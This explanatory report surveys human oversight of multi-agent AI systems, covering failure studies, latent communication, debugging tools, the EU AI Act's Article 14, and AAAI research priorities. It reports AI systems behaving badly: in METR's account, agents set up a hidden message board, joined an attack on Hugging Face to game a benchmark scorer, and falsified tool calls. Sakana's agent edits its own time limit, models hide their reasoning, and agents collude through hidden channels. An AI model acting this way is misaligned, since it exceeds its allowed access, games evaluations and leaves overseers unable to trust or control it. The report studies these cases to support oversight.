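| Checking the result | 24% | Checking wrongly; checking too little or not at all; stopping too early |

About a third of the failures arose between agents, but that share depends heavily on which failures are counted as such. The most common kind, a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, makes up 13.2 percent of all failures and could happen to an agent working alone. Without it, the share falls to 19 percent. Withholding information accounts for only 0.85 percent of all failures, and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9 percent. Cemri and colleagues concede that the cause is hard to diagnose, since when information is missing, one agent may have withheld it, another may have ignored it, or the system may have lost it.

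The labels are also imperfect. o1 found 77 percent of the failures that human experts had marked, and the experts agreed with 83 percent of the failures it reported.

In one trace, an agent had the username format required for a login but didn't send it to the agent supervising it. The supervisor didn't request it, and the logins kept failing. Because both agents wrote in plain language within the same system, Cemri and colleagues doubt that standard protocols such as MCP and A2A will solve such problems. They think agents are bad at inferring what information other agents need.

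They also found that design changes helped even with the same model. ChatDev, one of the seven systems, imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive. Defining roles more clearly, including giving the chief executive the final say, raised its success rate by 9.4 percent. Adding a check of the finished program against the overall goal raised it by 15.6 percent. Existing checks were often superficial. One chess program passed review because it compiled, without being tested against the rules of chess.

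These results come from older models, and newer evidence is mixed. *ToMAS* (2026) still describes agents that exchange messages successfully but fail to combine what each knows. It also cites studies in which simpler set-ups generally match or beat teams of agents at equal cost.

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *LatentLens* that teams performed better, but only part of the gain came from what the agents told each other. They tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on seven benchmarks. With four agents exchanging text, average accuracy rose from 77.1 to 80.6 percent for the smaller model and from 79.1 to 83.0 percent for the larger. In a control condition, the last agent saw the instructions for the earlier roles but nothing those agents had written, and it still scored 79.2 and 81.6 percent. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the instructions, and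 the messages added only about 1.4 points for each model.

### Messages made of numbers

Text is a slow way for agents to communicate because the sender has to generate a message one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the receiver then has to process all the tokens again. Inside a model, text exists as long lists of numbers, and *latent communication* passes these numbers directly to the other agent. Some methods send the model's internal representation of a word. Others send its *key-value cache*, which stores intermediate results from text the model has already processed so that it doesn't have to compute them again. A receiver that gets the cache can continue as if it had processed the same text itself.

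Numbers can also carry more information than words. Liu calculates that a single token conveys at most about 17 bits, while one internal state has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. Choosing a token discards the model's other candidates and their probabilities. But the raw capacity may not all hold useful content, and a text message can use many tokens.

Several methods have produced large gains in speed:

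- Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, report communication 8.5 times faster than text in early experiments.
- Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, reports that the receiver starts its answer up to 12.2 times sooner than with text.
- *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) reports better accuracy as well. On FanOutQA, a question-answering benchmark, its method finished tasks 1.3 to 8.0 times faster than text and was 7.3 to 20.7 percentage points more accurate.

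Each of these results comes from the method's developers. Yang and colleagues instead tested an existing method, LatentMAS, against a text version with the same four agents and instructions. The smaller model averaged 72.9 percent accuracy when agents exchanged numbers and 80.6 percent when they exchanged text. The larger model averaged 64.2 percent with numbers and 83.0 percent with text, and it did especially badly at writing code. Much of its loss came from the step that converts the sender's internal state into a form the receiver can take in. Removing that step largely restored its performance, so the result is stronger evidence against LatentMAS than against latent communication in general.

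An improvement in accuracy doesn't prove that the receiver used the message's content. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) replaced the sender's message with one it had produced for a different question. On a set of mathematics problems, the original message raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15.0 percentage points compared with no message. The message about the wrong question still raised it by 8.3 points, so only 6.7 points came from content relevant to the problem. People can't tell by looking that a latent message is about the wrong question, as they could with a text message.

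### Whether deployed agents should use them

Liu considers latent communication preferable when the agents work closely together, the user doesn't need to see the message, the models have compatible internal representations, and speed matters. Text is better when people have to oversee the work or when agents from different organisations need to connect. Latent communication also requires access to the internals of both models, which makes it impractical for an expenses agent contacting a hotel's agent.

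The main objection is that people can't read the messages. Even *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), which develops such a method, acknowledges that someone could use it to get around safety mechanisms that work on language. For example, a filter that searches messages for dangerous instructions would have no text to search.

Text doesn't guarantee honesty either. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models learned to encode their reasoning in a form people couldn't read, and in which simulated agents colluded through hidden messages without any training to do so. It treats text as an imperfect basis for oversight and the direct transfer of internal states as a separate concern. Even when text is unreliable, it has an advantage over latent communication. A reviewer can compare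 a misleading message with the original request and the log, as with the Tuesday dinner, but can't check a list of numbers that way.

Liu's condition that the user doesn't need to see the message is also hard to apply. The message that spoiled the dinner claim was an intermediate one, and nobody could have known beforehand that it would matter. Another model could translate the numbers into words, but the overseer would then have to trust the translation. Latent communication is easier to justify when agents only search or analyse documents and a person can check the result before anything happens. It is much harder to justify when one agent tells another to spend money or delete a file.

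### Reading and editing agents' conversations

Agents' conversations can be laborious to read even when people can understand them. When the five agents of Magentic-One looked up a baseball statistic, they exchanged 71 messages totalling 6,368 words and got the answer wrong. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) interviewed five developers at Microsoft, who described reading such conversations afterwards in one long text file. Agents often made a sensible plan, carried out the first few steps and then got stuck. To test a fix, the developers had to restart the task, and the same error might not recur.

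The researchers built AGDebugger to make this easier. The tool shows the messages between agents and lets the user pause the work or send a message of their own. It also saves each agent's state before every message, so the user can go back, edit an earlier message and let the agents continue from there. A chart shows how the conversation differs after each edit.

Six people first used the tool to look for errors in failed tasks. Each examined one task with the full tool and another with a version that couldn't reset the conversation. They described the errors equally well with both versions, although five of the six preferred the full one. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit.

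Eight other people then had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the correct answer, starting from a list of errors that the first group had found, and two succeeded. Participants made 24 edits, 14 of which made an instruction more specific. For example, one participant told the web-browsing agent to sort the table by walks and read the first row, instead of asking it to find the player with the most walks. The other edits simplified an instruction or changed the plan.

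Both people who succeeded had edited messages near the start of the conversation. Later edits often seemed to have no effect, possibly because the many earlier messages had more influence on the model. Participants also couldn't easily tell whether an edit had worked or the model had produced a different answer by chance.

All 14 participants had experience with language models and knew from the start that the agents had failed, which an ordinary overseer would first have to find out. AGDebugger also can't undo actions in the outside world, such as sending an email, so Epperson and colleagues suggest monitoring agents more closely and checking irreversible actions before they happen. The tool looks more useful for improving a team of agents during development than for supervising one that is already filing claims.

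### When a subagent is unsure

Anthropic and OpenAI have told their models to ask when a request is unclear, but a subagent may have no user to ask. It can ask its orchestrator, but the orchestrator may answer with its own guess. In the dinner example, asking would have helped only if the orchestrator had reread the employee's exact words.

In Claude Code, subagents are copies of Claude that work on different parts of a task at the same time. Anthropic acknowledges that this raises new questions about how users can understand and steer work that no longer appears as a single thread of actions, and says it is exploring ways to coordinate the agents. Training a model to ask questions isn't enough, because somebody also has to decide which questions should go to a person and which the orchestrating agent may answer.

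### A message board nobody had sanctioned

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some noticed one another through a shared software service and used it to set up a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the benchmark scored their work.

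METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI didn't pay METR for the investigation, but it provided free use of its models and could redact non-public information from the report. The agents included a highly persistent internal model, and many had received a task that was unintentionally impossible. These conditions are unusual, so we can't infer from the incident how often agents in ordinary use would do something similar.

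The agents were surprisingly well organised. One of them sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active, and of 30 agents METR selected at random, 9 had received work that traced back to that agent. The agents also adopted conventions such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with one another, and persuaded some agents to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. METR thinks they reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. These agents coordinated much better than those Cemri and colleagues saw in 2025, but they sometimes clashed and failed to find a general way to fool the scorer.

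The agents wrote in words rather than numbers, but often in a shorthand that outsiders found hard to follow. For example, "poisoned" described an agent that had already seen its answer by illegitimate means and believed the scorer would disqualify it. The investigators took "PHASEONE" for a stage in a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

The volume of messages made this worse. One person would need about 194 hours to read 70,000 messages at 10 seconds each. METR delegated much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". Its data also did not include a small fraction of the activity, and agents had communicated on other, less important boards.

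Roughly 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained tool calls that agents had falsified, although the cases METR noticed were all small tests. Reviewers can rely on a log as independent evidence only if the agents cannot alter it.

The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly took part. Checks on the intended message channels would have missed the board, but a monitor that read each agent's reasoning as it worked could have found signs of the attack without knowing that the board existed. Developers can also look for hidden channels by testing whether supposedly isolated agents can leave traces for one another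 in the services they share.

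## Authority, responsibility and the legal duty of human oversight

An overseer who notices a problem also needs to be able to act on it, which depends on their job as much as on the interface. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a company that uses AI in hiring. Applicants record answers to interview questions, software transcribes them, and an AI system rates each person's suitability from 0 to 100. A hiring manager then decides whom to invite. The transcription gets worse when the sound is poor, and worse still when the applicant's first language isn't English, so the system may underrate these applicants.

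A well-designed interface could warn the manager about a bad transcript, but the manager may still let the score stand. They might have 300 recordings to review in an afternoon, or not know the job well enough to judge the answers. In some companies they would need a superior's permission to invite someone the system rated poorly. If their boss judges them on how quickly they fill posts, they take a personal risk by slowing down. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly instead of examining it.

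### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over what it did. By absorbing the blame, this person protects the system and the organisations behind it.

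Passi and Singh apply the idea to people who use agents. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that "you're always in control" because the agent asks permission before consequential actions. Passi and Singh object that this assurance makes users responsible for preventing harm, whether or not the product gives them the means to do it.

Suppose the expenses agent splits the rejected hotel bill in two and shows the prompt "Submit hotel claim, part 2 of 2?" The employee clicks yes. Months later, an auditor concludes that someone split the bill to get around the nightly cap. The log shows the employee's name, the time and the approval. It probably doesn't show that the developer designed a prompt with no space to show the earlier rejection, or that the employer rolled out the agent without training anyone to use it. The developer and the employer also contributed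 to the false claim, but in the log only the employee appears to have made a decision.

Under Sterz and colleagues' account of responsibility, the employee had causal power, because a refusal would have stopped the claim, but lacked epistemic access. If the prompt had shown the rejection and the rule, and the employee had had time to read them, it would be fairer to blame them. The moral crumple zone therefore doesn't excuse everyone who clicks without reading. To decide who is responsible, an investigator has to find out what the person could have known and done at the time, which can't be established from a record of the click.

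### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it. In the hiring example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The table follows the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* and applies it to that example.

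| Paragraph | Requirement | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can effectively oversee the system during use, with suitable interface tools | The manager sees each score beside the recording and transcript |
| 2 | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | The main risk is discrimination; a foreseeable misuse is rejecting everyone below 50 without watching their recordings |
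| 3 | Measures match the system's risks, autonomy and context; the provider builds them in or identifies them for the deployer to carry out | The software flags poor audio; its instructions tell employers to watch those recordings |
| 4(a) | Overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and detect anomalies | The manager knows that accents can cause transcription errors |
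| 4(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | The manager knows that seeing a low score may colour their view of the interview |
| 4(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | The manager knows that 70 is a rating of fit, not a 70 percent chance of success |
| 4(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The manager can invite someone with a low score |
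| 4(e) | Overseers can intervene or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The manager can pause the scoring without losing applications |
| 5 | For remote biometric identification, two competent people separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it | Does not apply |

Under paragraph 1, a high-risk system that nobody can effectively oversee doesn't comply, however many people the deployer assigns to watch it. But the article doesn't define "effectively", and paragraph 4 requires its measures only "as appropriate and proportionate".

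Most of Article 14 concerns what the provider must make possible, and the deployer's main duties are in Article 26. In a summary included in Langer and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains that the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Together the articles cover expertise and authority fairly directly. Time would have to count as "support", and Article 14 doesn't address what happens to a manager who misses a hiring deadline because they stopped the system.

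Laws rarely mention a specific psychological tendency, as the AI Act does with automation bias. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the law concentrates on providers and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the requirement to be hard to enforce. A provider could warn about automation bias in the manual, but a manager who has read the warning may still defer to a wrong score.

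Only paragraph 5 specifies how many people must check a result. It requires two people to check separately when, for example, a system matches a face on a security camera against a database. Separate checks matter because otherwise each person may leave the job to the other, which is also a risk in the hiring case. A false match in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum can lead to an arrest or a deportation, but EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement in these areas as disproportionate.

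### Which systems it covers, and from when

The AI Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. One is AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts. The other is AI for listed sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and policing. There are exceptions, such as systems that only perform a preparatory task.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Until then, companies can follow Article 14 voluntarily.

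### How well the law fits agents

An agent that files expense claims is probably not high-risk, but it could become high-risk if the human resources department asks it to rank job applicants. The law classifies systems by purpose, and the provider of a general-purpose agent can't foresee every purpose or design oversight for each one. Article 25 of the Act partly deals with this by treating a company as the provider if it changes a general-purpose system's purpose to a high-risk one. That company knows what the agent is for, but it may be unable to change what the agent records or shows.

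Lauber-Rönsberg points out that people who use an agent privately have no duty to oversee it. She lists the oversight of more autonomous agents and the meaning of "preparatory task" as open questions. Agents make the exception for preparatory tasks harder to apply. A subagent that sorts applications into folders seems to do preparatory work, unless the orchestrator then invites only the people in the first folder.

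Some of the wording suits a system that gives advice better than one that acts. A manager can disregard a score but can't take back a rejection email that an agent has already sent. An agent is also harder to stop in a safe state than a scoring program, because a subagent at another company may keep working, or the agent may have withdrawn one interview slot before booking its replacement.

An explanatory passage in the Act's preamble fits agents better. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee built-in limits that the system itself cannot override. Such limits would have to withstand actions like those of Sakana AI's research agent, which tried to extend its own time limit by editing the code. They also work when the overseer is tired or busy.

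### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 40 policies that prescribe it. They assume that people can oversee algorithmic decisions, but he concludes from the evidence that people can't perform the functions these policies assign them.

Green (2022) argues that the rules therefore create a false sense of security. An agency that might have hesitated to adopt a flawed algorithm goes ahead because a person will check the results. The agency and the vendor can then avoid accountability when the algorithm harms someone. If he is right, an oversight rule can leave the public worse off than no rule, because without it the agency might never have adopted the algorithm.

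The argument depends heavily on the claim that people can't do the job. Many of the experiments on agents support that claim, including Anthropic's test with planted commands. But people's performance varies a lot with their circumstances. For example, Hossain and colleagues' participants approved far fewer unsafe requests when the prompt gave them more information.

This suggests the strongest reply to Green, which is that his evidence counts only against badly organised oversight. Gaube and colleagues share many of his concerns, and cite him on the illusion of control, but they treat oversight as work that an organisation has to assign, train people for and support with tools. The failure of one unsupported person doesn't show that a well-supported team would fail. Someone also has to deal with problems that appear only after adoption, particularly with agents, because a review beforehand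 can't examine steps that the agent hasn't yet chosen.

Green's two-stage alternative, which he calls *institutional oversight*, anticipates part of this reply. A welfare agency that wants an algorithm to flag suspicious benefit claims, for example, would first have to justify using an algorithm for this decision at all and present evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. It could run a trial in which caseworkers review claims that include known errors. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if that process approved it.

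Green's proposal allows human oversight only if an agency has evidence, before it adopts a system, that the overseers can do the job. Article 14 instead puts a duty on the provider to design for effective oversight, but it doesn't require a trial with real overseers. Green's version seems the better safeguard for decisions about benefits or policing. It is harder to apply to a private company's expenses agent, because there is no obvious public body to approve it. A single approval before adoption also wouldn't be enough, because the evidence can go out of date when a developer updates the model.

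### An experiment with biased hiring and lending advice

The European Commission's in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, has tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. In one task, which stood in for performance at work, the applicants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. In another, which stood in for repaying a bank, they received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back.

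The researchers trained two kinds of AI system on the results. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" kind used neither, which reduced accuracy from about 91 to 84.5 percent, although the researchers had no separate data to check these figures.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. One group decided alone, another had advice from the fair system, and a third had advice from the generic one. The advice included a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if they chose an applicant who had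 done well at the sums or repaid more of the loan.

| Condition | Participants | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | 474 | Bias disappeared | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Participants were just as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, despite the warning. But they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. In an earlier note, the EU Policy Lab (2024), the part of the Centre that ran the project, said overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

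The overseers overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences, which influenced their choices as much with AI as without it. Yet even though they followed the generic system's advice only weakly, it turned a preference for women into a preference for men. An employer who counted overrides would have seen many and might have concluded that oversight was working.

The experiment has several limits. Participants made hypothetical hires online for a few euros, and some of those interviewed afterwards questioned the choice of characteristics and the format of the advice. More importantly, nobody had asked participants to look for discrimination. Their pay depended on picking strong performers, and most would have earned more by following either system completely. This resembles the position of a hiring manager who is supposed to fill a post and check for bias at the same time. The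 experiment did not include trained overseers with a specific duty to prevent discrimination, so it can't show that they would also fail.

In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends moving from individual oversight to an integrated system that addresses both human and AI biases, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. These recommendations are close to Green's conclusion, and the Policy Lab is part of the European Commission, which proposed the AI Act.

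### Dividing up the work

Gaube and colleagues' framework separates the work that the AI supports from the work of overseeing the AI. An organisation using the framework describes the goals, technology, people and working conditions of each. One person can have a role in both. For example, a hiring manager who uses an AI score to choose applicants also oversees the system when judging whether the score is reliable for a particular applicant.

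People then oversee the system in a loop, monitoring it, assessing the risk, deciding what to do and intervening. In the hiring case, the manager gets a warning about a poor transcript and assesses the applicant without the score. A technician checks whether scores shift for whole groups of applicants and can stop the system if they do. A compliance officer decides whether reported problems amount to unfair treatment. They pass problems to one another because the technician can't judge an individual interview and the manager can't see a pattern across a thousand.

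The framework also helps identify where oversight failed. Monitoring requires that the right information is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires that the overseer can act and that a useful action is still possible. The split hotel bill could get past an employee at any of these points. The report may omit the rejection, or the employee may overlook it or not know that splitting bills is against the rules. The employee may lack permission to withdraw a claim, or the company may already have paid it. A clearer report would include the rejection and might keep the employee from overlooking it, but it would not fix the other problems.

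Passi and Singh divide the duties between builders, who develop agents, and deployers, the organisations that decide where people use them:

| Who | Duty | For the expenses agent |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Connect results to the work behind them | Clicking on a claim shows the receipt and any earlier rejection |
| Builder | Provide usable controls and explain what they do | A setting stops the agent from resubmitting rejected claims, with guidance on when to use it |
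| Builder | Adapt the information to the user and task | An occasional user gets an alert; an auditor gets the full trace |
| Deployer | Secure access to records and independent review before adopting the agent | The contract requires the vendor to keep logs and release them after an incident |
| Deployer | Give overseers authority, time and training | A named person can stop the agent and revoke its passwords, and has hours set aside for this |
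| Deployer | Organise oversight above the individual user | The finance team reviews samples and passes problems to a company-wide group |

This division goes further than the AI Act by having deployers settle access to logs before an incident. A deployer that waits depends on the vendor's goodwill. But a small company may have little power to demand such terms from a large AI developer, and Passi and Singh don't explain how it would get them.

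### Testing whether oversight works

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces harm. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, and the AI system wrongly gives low scores to 40 suitable applicants. Hiring managers accept 15 of them but also reject 10 suitable applicants whom the system had scored correctly. Wrongful rejections fall from 40 to 35, a reduction of 12.5 percent. The company's log would show 1,000 reviews and at least 25 overrides, which would make the oversight look much more effective than it was.

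Passi and Singh propose no such measure, but their recommendations imply a different kind of test. A company could pick a finished task and check whether a reviewer can reconstruct what the agent did, who had the authority to stop it and whether that person had time to look. They also want organisations to report failures of method as incidents, even when they cause no harm. The biology agent that used one fly to represent the whole group would then count as a failure, though a test based only on harm would probably miss it.

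An organisation can pass either test and fail the other. A company may keep excellent records and give its overseers full authority while they miss most errors. Another company's agent may have a low rate of harm so far mainly through luck. The Dagstuhl participants suggested measuring how often overseers detect and override wrong outputs, and comparing different ways of organising the work. Planting errors is one way to measure the detection rate.

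Measuring the reduction in harm is harder, because it requires an estimate of what would have happened without oversight. An employer never finds out how well the applicants it rejected would have done. It could ask an independent panel to rate a random sample of recordings without seeing the AI's scores or the managers' decisions. It could then use those ratings to count how many wrongful rejections the managers prevented and how many they caused. The panel could be biased too, so its ratings would allow a comparison but would not prove who was suitable.

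## What professional bodies say research should do next

Measuring the harm that overseers prevent is one of many open problems in this field. Several professional societies have published views on which problems researchers should tackle and what developers should do in the meantime. The broadest list comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers. The report of its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research, published in March 2025, covers 17 topics and is written for researchers, policy makers and funding agencies (AAAI, 2025).

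### Whose views the AAAI panel reports

Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, chose 24 researchers to write the report with her between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The findings are the panel members' own opinions. The panel also surveyed the AAAI community and received 475 responses, 67 percent from people who worked mainly at universities and 53 percent from North America.

Far fewer people answered the questions on any one topic. The published percentages fit a group of 167 respondents for agents and 160 for ethics and safety, each about a third of the total. The panel reports that 51.5 percent consider teams of language-model agents essential for sustainable AI, which is about 86 people. Respondents chose their topics, so the answers probably come from people who already cared about them.

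The report is also old for this subject, since the panel wrote its chapter on agents in late 2024, about when Anthropic released MCP and several months before Google introduced A2A.

### Agents that negotiate with other agents

Virginia Dignum and Michael Wooldridge led the chapter on agents, much of which is history. By the mid-1990s, researchers imagined agents that each worked for one person and dealt with other people's agents. The people's goals could conflict, so an agent needed social skills such as negotiation and argument as well as the ability to solve problems. For example, an employee may want a copy of a hotel bill quickly, while the hotel wants to protect its guests' data.

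Game theory, the study of how self-interested parties interact, became the main theoretical basis for this work. It led to some successful applications, including systems that allocate security patrols at US airports, but fewer than researchers had hoped. The panel thinks the field has still not achieved its original aim of building robust agents that can coordinate and reason over long periods. It also doubts that the companies now building agents have learned much from the earlier work.

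It asks researchers to do three things:

- find out what teams of agents gain and lose when some members use generative AI
- study how language models could improve negotiation and decisions between agents while keeping them safe and ethical
- design teams of agents that remain transparent and affordable as they grow

Only the panel's request for transparency comes close to addressing human oversight, and it doesn't specify what a person should be able to see. The panel also asks for better negotiation, but doesn't ask how one agent should pass a user's permission to another. Security researchers have since found a serious gap in how A2A handles this.

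The survey respondents seem more worried about supervision. Asked about the challenges of using language models in teams of agents, 59.3 percent chose the difficulty of interpreting the models and 50.9 percent chose security risks. Slightly more, 59.9 percent, chose the mismatch between a model's general knowledge and what a particular system needs. Some respondents also wrote that such teams need robust communication protocols and structured governance.

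The panel's figures show little of the debate it describes over whether to build such teams at all. It contrasts the 51.5 percent who consider them essential with the 42.3 percent who disagree that they add unnecessary complexity, but both groups hold a favourable view.

Governance was more prominent when the panel returned to the subject in June 2026. *AAAI presidential panel* (Smith, 2026) lists three topics for that discussion, including how to deal with alignment and governance in agents. Wooldridge took part with two speakers from outside the original panel, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Kartik Talamadupula of Oracle.

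### Trustworthy systems and people's trust

The panel calls an AI system factual if it avoids false statements, and trustworthy if it is also understandable, robust and respectful of human values. Both terms describe the system itself, so a system could meet the panel's definition of trustworthy while its users still trusted it too much or too little.

The survey asked which kinds of research would make systems more trustworthy:

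| Approach | Rated important or very important |
|---|---|
| New neural network designs | 77% |
| Models that describe their reasoning | 70% |
| Understandable models in place of neural networks | 61% |
| Human-like personalities | 24% |

None of these approaches involves studying users, and the second helps only if the descriptions are accurate. Respondents gave low priority to human-like personalities, which might well raise people's trust without improving the system.

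Most respondents (59 percent) agreed that trustworthiness as currently formulated is ill-defined, and about 60 percent doubted that researchers would soon solve trustworthiness or factuality. Some commented that it makes no sense to call a system trustworthy without saying for what purpose, which is close to the idea of calibrated trust. The panel's follow-up discussion in July 2026 was mostly about technical remedies. Smith lists fine-tuning, retrieving documents before answering, checking outputs and simplifying models.

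### Evaluation that includes the user

The panel's chapter on evaluation, led by Karen Myers, comes closest to the concerns of overseers. Developers mostly test models on benchmarks, which reveal little about how a system will perform when used by people who aren't AI experts. The panel wants evaluators to check whether users can understand what a system does and redirect it, and whether a system meant to help people improves what they and the system achieve together.

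Three of the chapter's five research requests bear directly on overseeing agents:

- *Safety of systems that act.* The panel wants frameworks for evaluating the safety of agents that can take actions in the world. The reliability profile by Rabanser and colleagues is one attempt.
- *Human engagement.* It wants evaluation methods that directly address how people engage with AI. The experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues are an example on a small scale.
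- *Long deployments.* It wants better ways to monitor systems over extended periods, especially if their behaviour changes. This has had less attention. Most of the experiments on oversight last an hour or two, which is too short to learn how people supervise an agent after a year.

The other requests are for more transparent machine learning models and a better understanding of trade-offs, such as whether greater transparency is worth its drawbacks. For approval prompts, one drawback is the time they take from the user.

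In the survey, 75 percent agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluation is holding back AI research. Only 58 percent thought that organisations would be reluctant to deploy AI without better evaluation. The panel thinks this gap reflects concern that companies are rushing applications into use. The panel may be right, but the second question asked respondents to predict what organisations would do, and they could expect companies to go ahead for many reasons. When asked for the biggest obstacle to evaluation, 40 percent chose the lack of suitable methods, 26 percent the opacity of the systems and 18 percent the cost and time.

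### Formal guarantees

In its chapter on reasoning, the panel also asks researchers to combine *plausible* reasoning, which language models produce and which may be wrong, with *sound* formal reasoning, whose conclusions must be true if the premises are. The aim is for AI systems to offer some guarantee of correctness, which the panel considers particularly important for agents that act autonomously. Such a guarantee would reduce how much an overseer has to check.

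For example, a company could write its expenses policy as a set of logical rules. Before the agent submitted a claim, a program would check it against the rules and block it if it exceeded the nightly cap or split a single bill. Amazon Web Services already offers a similar check for language model output.

Such a check doesn't become less reliable with repetition, but its guarantee covers only the rules and facts it is given. If the model misreads $280 on a receipt as $180, the program will correctly prove that $180 is under a $200 cap. It also can't determine whether the employee wanted to claim the minibar unless someone has written that down.

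Members of the AAAI community seem to value guarantees less than the panel does. When asked what a process needs before it counts as reasoning, 72.5 percent of those who answered chose the ability to provide explanations, and only 37.4 percent chose guaranteed correctness. The panel responds that researchers may need to explain the value of formal methods better. Smith reports that a January 2026 discussion covered guarantees again, along with reasons why AI models shouldn't imitate human reasoning.

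### Who is responsible for a system with many makers

Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell led the chapter on ethics and safety, which is mostly questions. One is whether developers should check a system when it is ready for release, build safety in from the start, or monitor it throughout its use. Another is what early signs would show that a system is escaping human control, which has become a more practical question since OpenAI's agents set up their own message board in July 2026.

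The panel also asks how to assign responsibility when different groups build the parts of a system, and whether a modular design with clear requirements for each part would help. If the expenses agent reaches the hotel's agent through a travel agency's agent, three companies may each have supplied one of the agents. Clear requirements would make it easier to find the company whose agent broke them. They would help less if every agent met its requirements but a message lost its meaning as it passed between them.

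Survey respondents chose misinformation most often as an ethical challenge (75 percent), followed by privacy (58.8 percent) and responsibility (49.4 percent). More respondents supported education (74.4 percent) and technical research (71.9 percent) than regulation (60.6 percent) as ways to make AI safer.

### Two earlier lists

AAAI had already written a research agenda in 2019 with the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), part of the Computing Research Association (CRA). The resulting *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* made interaction with people one of its main research areas and set goals for 2040. It divided the area into combining speech, gesture and other channels of communication, collaborating with people, supporting interactions between people, and making AI systems trustworthy.

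The roadmap illustrates these goals with imagined users. Charlie leads a team of materials scientists whose AI system reads the literature, designs experiments and runs them with robotic equipment. When the system displays its model of the team's goal, Charlie notices a missing constraint and adds it. A colleague sees that the system relies on a weak causal relationship and tells it to ignore that relationship. Hollis sells customised devices online, and her system contacts her only when a customer's request requires a change to the basic design. In today's terms for agents, Charlie's team steers and monitors, while Hollis is an approver.

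Developers have since built much of the technology. In 2019, personal assistants could handle short spoken commands but not a dialogue that built on earlier turns, and agents now work for hours on one request. The oversight in Charlie's story has been harder to achieve. Her colleague spots a weak assumption at a glance, but participants in the Magentic-UI studies missed many such assumptions even when looking for errors. The roadmap also called for systems that express uncertainty in a way people understand, and experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that ordinary model explanations still don't do this.

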